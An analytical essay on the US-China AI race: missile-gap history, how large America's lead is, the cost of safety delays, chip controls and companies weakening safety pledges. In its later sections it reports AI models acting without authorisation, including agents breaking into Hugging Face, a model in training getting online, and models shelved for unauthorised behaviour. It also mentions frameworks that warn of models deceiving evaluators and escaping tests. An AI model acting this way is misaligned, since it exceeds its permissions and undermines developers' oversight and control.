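There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the process Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

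American actions may matter more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that chip restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. However, China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so the controls may have made Beijing more determined to build its own chips but weren't the original reason.

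### The missile gap

America has raced against an overestimated rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, and many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

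American intelligence agencies kept lowering their estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 by 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

America already had several dozen missiles by the end of 1961. The 1958 figures were estimates of what the Soviet Union could build if it gave missiles a high priority, but many Americans took them as estimates of what it was building. The first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, so the Soviet Union built very few and waited for a better one.

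Both sides contributed to the mistake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, still thought the Soviets had at least 120 launchers. The Army and Navy thought there were only a few, and satellite photographs proved them right.

The correction didn't stop the build-up. Kennedy's government began deploying Minuteman missiles in 1962, and the force reached 1,000 in 1967 under Lyndon Johnson. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than America. Both countries ended up in the race that Americans had imagined, though the false alarm wasn't the only cause, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want a large force.

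The missile gap is a better comparison for China's aims than for its abilities. The Soviet Union had four missiles in 1961, while Chinese developers have models that can compete with America's best. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 it expected the Soviets to get an atomic bomb most probably in 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. The missile gap shows that fear can produce a bad estimate, but we can't infer from it whether the current estimate of China is bad.

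### Who benefits from the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this kind of criticism to AI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to human-level AI as mainly between American companies.

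One of Transformer's examples closely resembles the missile gap. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

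Opponents of regulation have used China in the same way. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

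The desire to win the race can justify opposite policies. Anthropic says America must stop selling China advanced chips to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The desire to win is therefore little help to a government deciding which guardrails it can adopt without falling behind.

None of this shows that the story is false. A company can profit from a correct warning, just as Anthropic could propose a good safety law that hurts its rivals. The criticism also comes partly from a small circle of researchers. Transformer's article is based on a study that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both. Settling whether the story is true requires evidence about China.

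### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from technologies such as electricity when many industries learn to use them. This takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Ding therefore doubts that inventing a technology first makes a country powerful.

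One of his examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals. But America, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy, because its industries adopted machine tools more widely and it trained more mechanical engineers to use them. Japan later dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but America stayed ahead economically as computers spread through its industries.

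If AI is like this, a guardrail on the newest models would do a country little harm. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, for example, wouldn't stop factories or hospitals from adopting last year's model, which most of them probably haven't made full use of yet. A rule that made it hard for hospitals to use AI at all would do more harm.

Ding's argument doesn't mean there is no competition, though. The writer Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants America to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and help workers use AI, because otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that China is putting its models into ports and power grids in countries along its Belt and Road trade network. Ding has also argued that people overestimate China's technological power, because China is worse at spreading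 new technologies than at inventing them.

The strongest objection is that superintelligence may be unlike electricity, which made factories much more productive only after people redesigned them. An AI that could do research by itself might design better weapons, or its own successors, long before most companies had learned to use it. Ding's history is a good guide only if the gains from AI still depend on how quickly people adapt to it.

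### What China is pursuing

Chinese policy mostly follows the path Ding describes. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its targets for adoption of the new generation of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

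The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, is less clear. It includes a promise to explore ways of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and according to the newsletter High Capacity, most official documents use it in that sense. At a special meeting of China's top leaders in 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new industrial transformation, but he did not mention AGI.

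Spending also suggests that China isn't trying as hard as America to build the most powerful system:

- **Start-ups:** The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.
- **Data centres:** Alibaba's $53 billion plan covers three years, or about $18 billion a year. American companies are spending hundreds of billions.
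- **State money:** The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing over five years, but much of this can go to chips, robots and factories instead of frontier models.

These figures contradict what Alexandr Wang told Congress when he ran the military contractor Scale AI. Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, said China was spending three times as much on AI as America.

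Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, however, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips and might spend more if they could. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies with fewer chips and less capital. If so, China's focus on adoption is partly a response to scarcity and could change if China learned to make enough good chips.

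China's AI companies are more openly ambitious than its government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

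Some of the talk about AGI in China is advertising. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that it's "all about bubbles". Qian also advises people to ask what someone means by AGI and who in China they are talking about. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so a company that says it is pursuing AGI might be building robots. But Wu's description of a self-improving superintelligence is close to what Altman and Amodei describe.

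State support for chips is the best evidence that Beijing wants more than AI adoption, but China would need its own chips even if adoption were its only goal, particularly while America can cut off the supply. In 2024 Beijing created a third national chip fund worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Huawei has built large computing systems around its own Ascend chips, and in August 2025 UTS expected a harder push for self-sufficiency after Beijing questioned Nvidia about the security of its products. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate about whether China is racing to AGI, and the side arguing that it is begins with the state's "big funds".

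The evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese state is not racing, at least for now, but that some of its companies are. This distinction matters less than it would in America, because Beijing has more power over its companies. It could order a company to stop or give it the chips it needed.

### Beijing's position and its rules

China presents itself as a supporter of joint governance. It released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry on 14 September 2026 about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warnings about China. A spokesman replied that "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance.

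Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's description of China and had taken no position on any particular way of slowing down. The reply doesn't prove that Beijing would reject a limit applied equally to both countries. But China isn't asking for a slowdown, and a general one would be hard to reconcile with its adoption targets.

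Two Chinese commentaries, neither of them an official statement, describe this mixture of rivalry and cooperation more openly. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in frontier models or chips. It suggests that they agree on "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", with strict limits on sharing military AI and closer work on safety and incident reports. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a *China Daily* article republished by a centre at Tsinghua University, also expresses hope that competition can be turned into cooperation.

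China regulates public AI products more strictly than frontier research. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. They must also follow rules on content, labelling and training data, and regulators can inspect their data and algorithms.

AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by a Chinese standards committee, goes much further into the dangers that worry Amodei. It names recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is voluntary guidance, and it gives no outsider a right to ongoing access to a company.

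The binding rules also leave important gaps. They apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public, so they might not cover a model that the company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhao says that simply releasing an open-weight model may not clearly count as a public service. In September 2026 China's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their test environments, but the new guides on AI agents weren't mandatory.

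The framework is mixed evidence about China's aims. It warns about losing control of AI, which gives the two countries something to cooperate on. But it also treats self-improving AI as a serious possibility, which makes it harder to believe that nobody in the Chinese system is thinking about superintelligence.

### Could China get there without trying to?

China might reach superintelligence soon after America even if Beijing only wanted better AI for its factories. In November 2024 DeepSeek previewed a model that worked through problems step by step, about two months after OpenAI released its first one. Followers can learn from published research, hire people who know the methods and use distillation to copy a model's abilities. They also know which approaches worked.

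This is a good reason not to rely on China's present aims. America and China would eventually both have dangerous systems, so guardrails in one country wouldn't be enough. The same point is a weaker reason for America to rush. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American ones, they will slow down when the Americans do. But if they can advance on their own, they may catch up during an American pause and then overtake the American companies.

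Beijing could also change its mind. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American AI Action Plan, said in December 2025 that China's government didn't seem committed to AGI. He worried that if it committed later, catching up would be harder, with possibly dangerous results (quoted in Qian, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). That danger gives America reason to prepare for a Chinese drive toward AGI while trying not to provoke one.

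Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington hasn't always behaved as if it were in a race towards superintelligence, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is already real, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) he describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Someone can agree with him about the military and commercial rivalry and still doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence.

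### What would settle the question

Speeches won't settle it, because governments have reasons to hide their ambitions and companies have reasons to exaggerate theirs. Better evidence would be something Beijing would probably do if it wanted superintelligence first, but not if it mainly wanted widespread adoption:

| What to look for | What a state drive for superintelligence would probably involve | Evidence so far |
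|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Officials take scarce chips from many companies and give them to one or two projects | Transformer found no concerted move to do this |
| Use of chips | Most new computing power goes to training larger models or automating AI research, at the expense of customers | Policy favours adoption, but outsiders can't see how companies divide their chips |
| Secrecy | Leading companies stop publishing research and releasing open-weight models | Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly, though Reuters reported that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to America |
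| Response to an equal limit | Beijing refuses a limit on training that both countries could check | Neither government has publicly offered one |

Control of chips is probably the most informative sign of whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Building it quickly would take a huge amount of computing power, and concentrating China's limited supply on one project would leave less for the companies trying to meet the country's adoption targets. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because a company might stop releasing its models simply to make more money.

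The most direct test of China's intentions would be to offer limits that leave both countries the same room to develop AI. A refusal of Amodei's plan would reveal less, because the plan combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls. China could reject it either because it wants to win or because it doesn't want to stay behind.

In 1961, satellite photographs of launch sites could settle how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

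## How large is the lead, and how much delay would it pay for?

Even if Beijing isn't racing to build superintelligence, Chinese companies could catch up while American ones waited. How long America can safely wait depends largely on how far ahead it is, and people disagree about that. In September 2026 Trump told the UN that America led by a lot. The same month, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

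### Measuring the lead in months

One way to measure the lead is by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared models in five fields and included two tests that developers could not have trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of the same kind.

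| Who is behind whom | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | General | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind leading American models | Five fields | 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
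| GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Amodei's estimate, that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, is at the high end of these figures.

The lag of open-weight models is a fair guide to China's lag, although open-weight and Chinese models aren't the same group. In 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than a preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

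The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI found that the best models gain about 14 points a year.

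Epoch also gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. And American companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, by Amodei's account, and comparisons of public models during that time understated America's lead.

A gap in test scores can represent a long or short time, depending on how quickly the leaders are improving on that test. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on a test called LiveBench in October, down from 9% in May. These widely reported gaps are small, but they could represent a long time if the leaders are improving slowly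 on those tests. By contrast, on Epoch's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, while open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points.

Rankings are even less stable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models.

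Another weakness of all the figures in months is that they measure how long a follower took to reach an old level, while how long America can delay without losing its lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the current one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model released only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

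If the leaders have just made a large jump, followers may take longer to catch up than they did last time. In April 2026, two American models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded, and AISI didn't know whether open-weight models would repeat them as quickly. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

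The gap may have grown since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, but that projection depends on American companies preventing distillation. The best Chinese model scored 47 on the general index that Kimi K3 had climbed in July, compared with 65 for the best American model, but the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

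The best estimate of the lead seems to be six to eight months for public models in the autumn of 2026. CAISI's comparison, the latest hacking results and the stricter versions of Epoch's test all fall within that range. Someone who considers losing the race a catastrophe might still plan for a lead of only four months.

### Companies have weeks, not months

American companies are much closer to one another than China is to them. By Epoch's count, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks.

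Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use about a fifth of a seven-month national lead. For a company that had just taken first place, the same delay would use most of the time it could expect to stay there. But when one company waits, its American rivals carry on, so the country's lead shrinks by at most the short gap between that company and the next American one. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason for a single company to refuse a delay, much weaker than fear of Google or OpenAI.

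A slowdown that binds every American company, by contrast, keeps the companies in the same places relative to one another but shrinks the country's lead.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose Amodei's proposed wait lasts 75 days and a new generation of models arrives every six months. If all American progress stopped during each wait while China's continued, America would lose about two and a half months of its lead every six months. A six-month lead would be gone in about 14 months.

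That is an upper limit on the lead lost if both countries otherwise advance at a steady pace, because companies could still do research with their older models, build data centres and plan the next training run. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that giving up AI assistance altogether would slow the company's progress by roughly half. A wait rules out only the newest models, so it should slow progress by less than that.

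Chinese progress should also slow to the extent that it depends on copying America's. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last under different assumptions:

| American progress lost during each wait | Chinese progress is independent | Half of Chinese progress depends on American progress |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14 months | 29 months |
| Half of it | 29 months | 58 months |

The right-hand column is probably too generous at first, since Chinese developers would still have months of earlier American work to learn from.

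If Chinese companies advance independently, American companies with a seven-month lead can lose only seven months of progress before Chinese companies catch up. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, they can lose 14 months. If Chinese companies rely that heavily on American work, the lead could allow the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A full two years would require a much larger lead or Chinese participation in the delay.

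The arithmetic also changes if AI greatly speeds up AI research, which is the situation the waits are meant for. In the earlier example, each new model doubled the speed of research, and companies waited three months before using it. Now add a rival that is six months behind, has the same chips and never waits:

| Model | Month the leader finishes it, with waits | Month the rival finishes it, without waits |
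|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 14 |
| Fifth | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Sixth | 21.5 | 21.8 |
| Seventh | 22.3 | 21.9 |

The rival overtakes the leader about 14 months after the leader's first wait begins, even though the leader never stops working. Each wait sets the leader back more as research speeds up, because the leader gives up the help of a more powerful model. This is a serious objection to a fixed wait without an agreement that includes China.

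But the example assumes that the rival has enough chips to turn better models into faster research, and China is short of chips. It also assumes that the doubling continues, which may be wrong. Discussing Amodei's second essay, thezvi thinks America has more room than Amodei believes, partly because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. A Chinese company that caught up might then slow down because it would have nobody left to copy.

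### How followers catch up

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, is the most disputed way to catch up. US agencies accused Chinese developers of it in September, but several leading developers deny that they owe their progress to it.

American companies have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with these obstacles.

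Copying may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing attacks. Perhaps American models refuse most requests to write attacks, so a model trained on their outputs gets few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards against misuse also protect part of the lead.

Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be worse. A thief with a complete copy could run the model at once and remove its safeguards, which would end the developer's lead on that model. The thief would still need chips to run it, and might not know how to train the next one. But a developer that used a year's lead for careful testing while leaving its weights badly protected could lose the whole benefit to one theft, so security has to come before any plan to use the lead for safety.

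When a developer releases an open-weight model, as Bessent wants more American companies to do, rivals can get it without stealing it. From that day, the lead on any ability in the model is only the time others need to find enough chips.

China's open-weight releases matter mainly because they give defenders less time. If a closed American model can break into company networks today, then in four to seven months attackers may have an open-weight model that can do the same. That model may also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

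Some guardrails help to preserve a lead. If a company keeps a dangerous model private during testing, rivals can't distil it and attackers can't use it. The company loses revenue, but the country may lose little ground, especially if the company can still use the model for research. Halting training or internal research, however, slows the leader directly. A government worried about China should therefore object much less to delays in release than to delays in training.

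### Chips and export controls

Copying doesn't remove the need for computing power. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI finds that several other supposed Chinese advantages would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but factories use most of it, and electricity can't replace chips. China trains many engineers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian thinks the main limit on China is its supply of advanced chips and memory.

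American policy has both eased and restricted Chinese developers' access to chips. Permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips give them a legal supply. Until recently they could also train models on chips rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A tighter rule on this kind of remote access took effect in November 2026. Amodei wants Congress to go further and pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

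The case for the controls is that they slow China without slowing America. If they keep China from training larger models, America's lead lasts longer and its companies have more time for testing. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Huawei's next chip also appears far weaker than Nvidia's Rubin, which on paper can run models at about 25 times the speed. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips.

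The case against the controls is that scarcity makes Chinese companies more independent. DeepSeek has been moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Bloomberg Intelligence's Robert Lea thinks Chinese researchers are getting better at fitting models to the hardware they have, which could weaken the controls. Each restriction also gives Beijing another reason to think that an American slowdown is a trick to keep China behind, and Beijing has promised to retaliate. However, China had begun investing in its own chips before the main controls.

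The benefits of chip controls come sooner than the drawbacks. A developer that loses access to chips this month has to delay its next model, while a competitive chip industry takes years to build. The controls therefore make more sense if, as Amodei thinks, the greatest danger may come within a year or two. They are less suited to a treaty that has to last decades, because in that time China might develop its own chips and have less reason to trust America.

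Whether the time helps with safety depends on what America does with it. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which doesn't set a stopping point either. If officials always want a larger lead before they accept any delay, controls will make America's victory more likely without making its AI safer. A law could prevent this by tying the delay to the lead, for example by requiring longer tests when the measured lead grows.

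### What would settle the question

To determine how long America could delay without losing its lead, researchers would first need to compare the best unreleased models in both countries, using tests that neither side's developers had seen. More precise rankings of public models wouldn't be enough. Evaluators embedded in American labs could test the American models. Nobody has offered similar access in China, so estimates of what its unreleased models can do would still depend on later releases and intelligence gathering.

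They would also need to know how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Two measures taken in the autumn of 2026 created an unplanned experiment. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in October, and Washington restricted remote access to chips in November. If Chinese models keep up through 2027 anyway, their developers depend less on the United States than American officials hope, and each month of American delay will use up nearly a month of the lead. If the models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Comparing companies might help, since the chip rule should hurt a developer that already uses Huawei's chips less than one that rented Nvidia's abroad.

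The progress lost to a waiting period is easier to measure. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model to advance its research. METR's staff could compare how fast similar projects move during those two weeks and afterwards. A 75-day wait would set research back about a week if work slows by a tenth during the wait, and more than five weeks if it slows by half.

Even with perfect measurements, a government would have to decide how much of its lead to give up based on which outcome it fears more. One that considers coming second as bad as a disaster will want a large reserve in case the estimates are wrong, while one that mainly fears losing control of AI will accept a smaller reserve.

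## Have companies kept their safety promises under competition?

Companies have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to wait, however much delay America's lead would allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened safety promises, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason. But in 2026 both companies paused training and held back models, in some cases to their real disadvantage.

### Promises that companies weakened

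At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each promised to set a limit on the risk it would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that limit. METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, so about three in five signatories had published one. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu were not on METR's list.

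Publishing a safety framework was easier than keeping to it. The companies set their own limits and could change them later, and the commitments gave nobody the power to enforce them. Anthropic's (2026) summary of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, for example, is the company's own account.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks. Anthropic's uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that an ASL-3 model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons.

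| Framework | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on defining levels | September 2023: "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | May 2025: general thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised |
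| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on pausing | September 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while Anthropic has a significant lead |

Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI can lower its requirements only after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing them the same help. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable model adds to the danger. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

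The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but some dangers take time to find. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had been found only two months into testing.

Anthropic's failure to define ASL-4 in time is weaker evidence about competition, because the company may have found it hard to describe dangers that no model yet posed. Still, it had promised to define ASL-4 before it built an ASL-3 model, and it went ahead without doing so. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

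Competition clearly played a part when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Anthropic also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

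Kaplan has a reasonable point that if one company stops and the others don't, the world may be no safer. But the pledge was most useful when rivals were close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. It accepts Kaplan's logic and finds the change more worrying for that reason, since the company could drop its promise without anyone acting in bad faith.

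Anthropic has also written a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's AI safety law. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework contains no binding rules about how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed flexibility in both documents.

Companies also loosen safeguards because customers dislike them. By September 2026 Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It had also required companies to let it store their data so it could monitor for misuse, then introduced a way to monitor without storing the data. If the new system works as well as the old one, Anthropic has made monitoring less of a commercial disadvantage without making people less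 safe.

### Models that companies held back

At the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so, at least briefly:

| Action in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's hacking ability | About four months | In part, for a shorter time |
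| OpenAI pauses some training in August | The Hugging Face breach and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic pauses some training in August | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks | OpenAI had already paused |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | A model in training got online | 11 days | Not publicly |
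| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Indefinite, but a newer version was out by mid-November | Not publicly |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Not publicly |
| Anthropic adopts a waiting rule | No incident | 14 days for each new frontier model | Not publicly |

Amodei had held models back before. In the summer of 2022 he withheld the first Claude for fear of starting a race, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race began anyway, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In February 2025 his safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests while rivals were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a large investment round. After nearly a week the team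 concluded the model was weaker than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

Anthropic made a much bigger sacrifice by delaying the wider release of Mythos. In a draft announcement that leaked in March 2026, it described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to release it to selected organisations first, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic kept selling its other models while those organisations used Mythos and everyone else waited.

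Outsiders could confirm that Anthropic was withholding Mythos, since its partners had the model and the public couldn't buy it, but they couldn't confirm why. A shortage of suitable chips might also have made such a large model expensive to offer widely that spring. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

Google later followed part of the example. When it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, it gave access to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the Trump administration's voluntary pre-release access scheme (Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026)). On 13 October, Google announced that everyone could use the model (Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). Defenders therefore had about two weeks before general release, compared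 with about four months for Mythos. A shorter period may have been enough for Argon, since other companies were already selling powerful models.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). But by 18 November GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the world on a general index, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). OpenAI had given up only one version and several weeks. Outsiders could test whether GPT-6.2 behaved well, but they couldn't compare it with GPT-6.1 because they had never had access to it.

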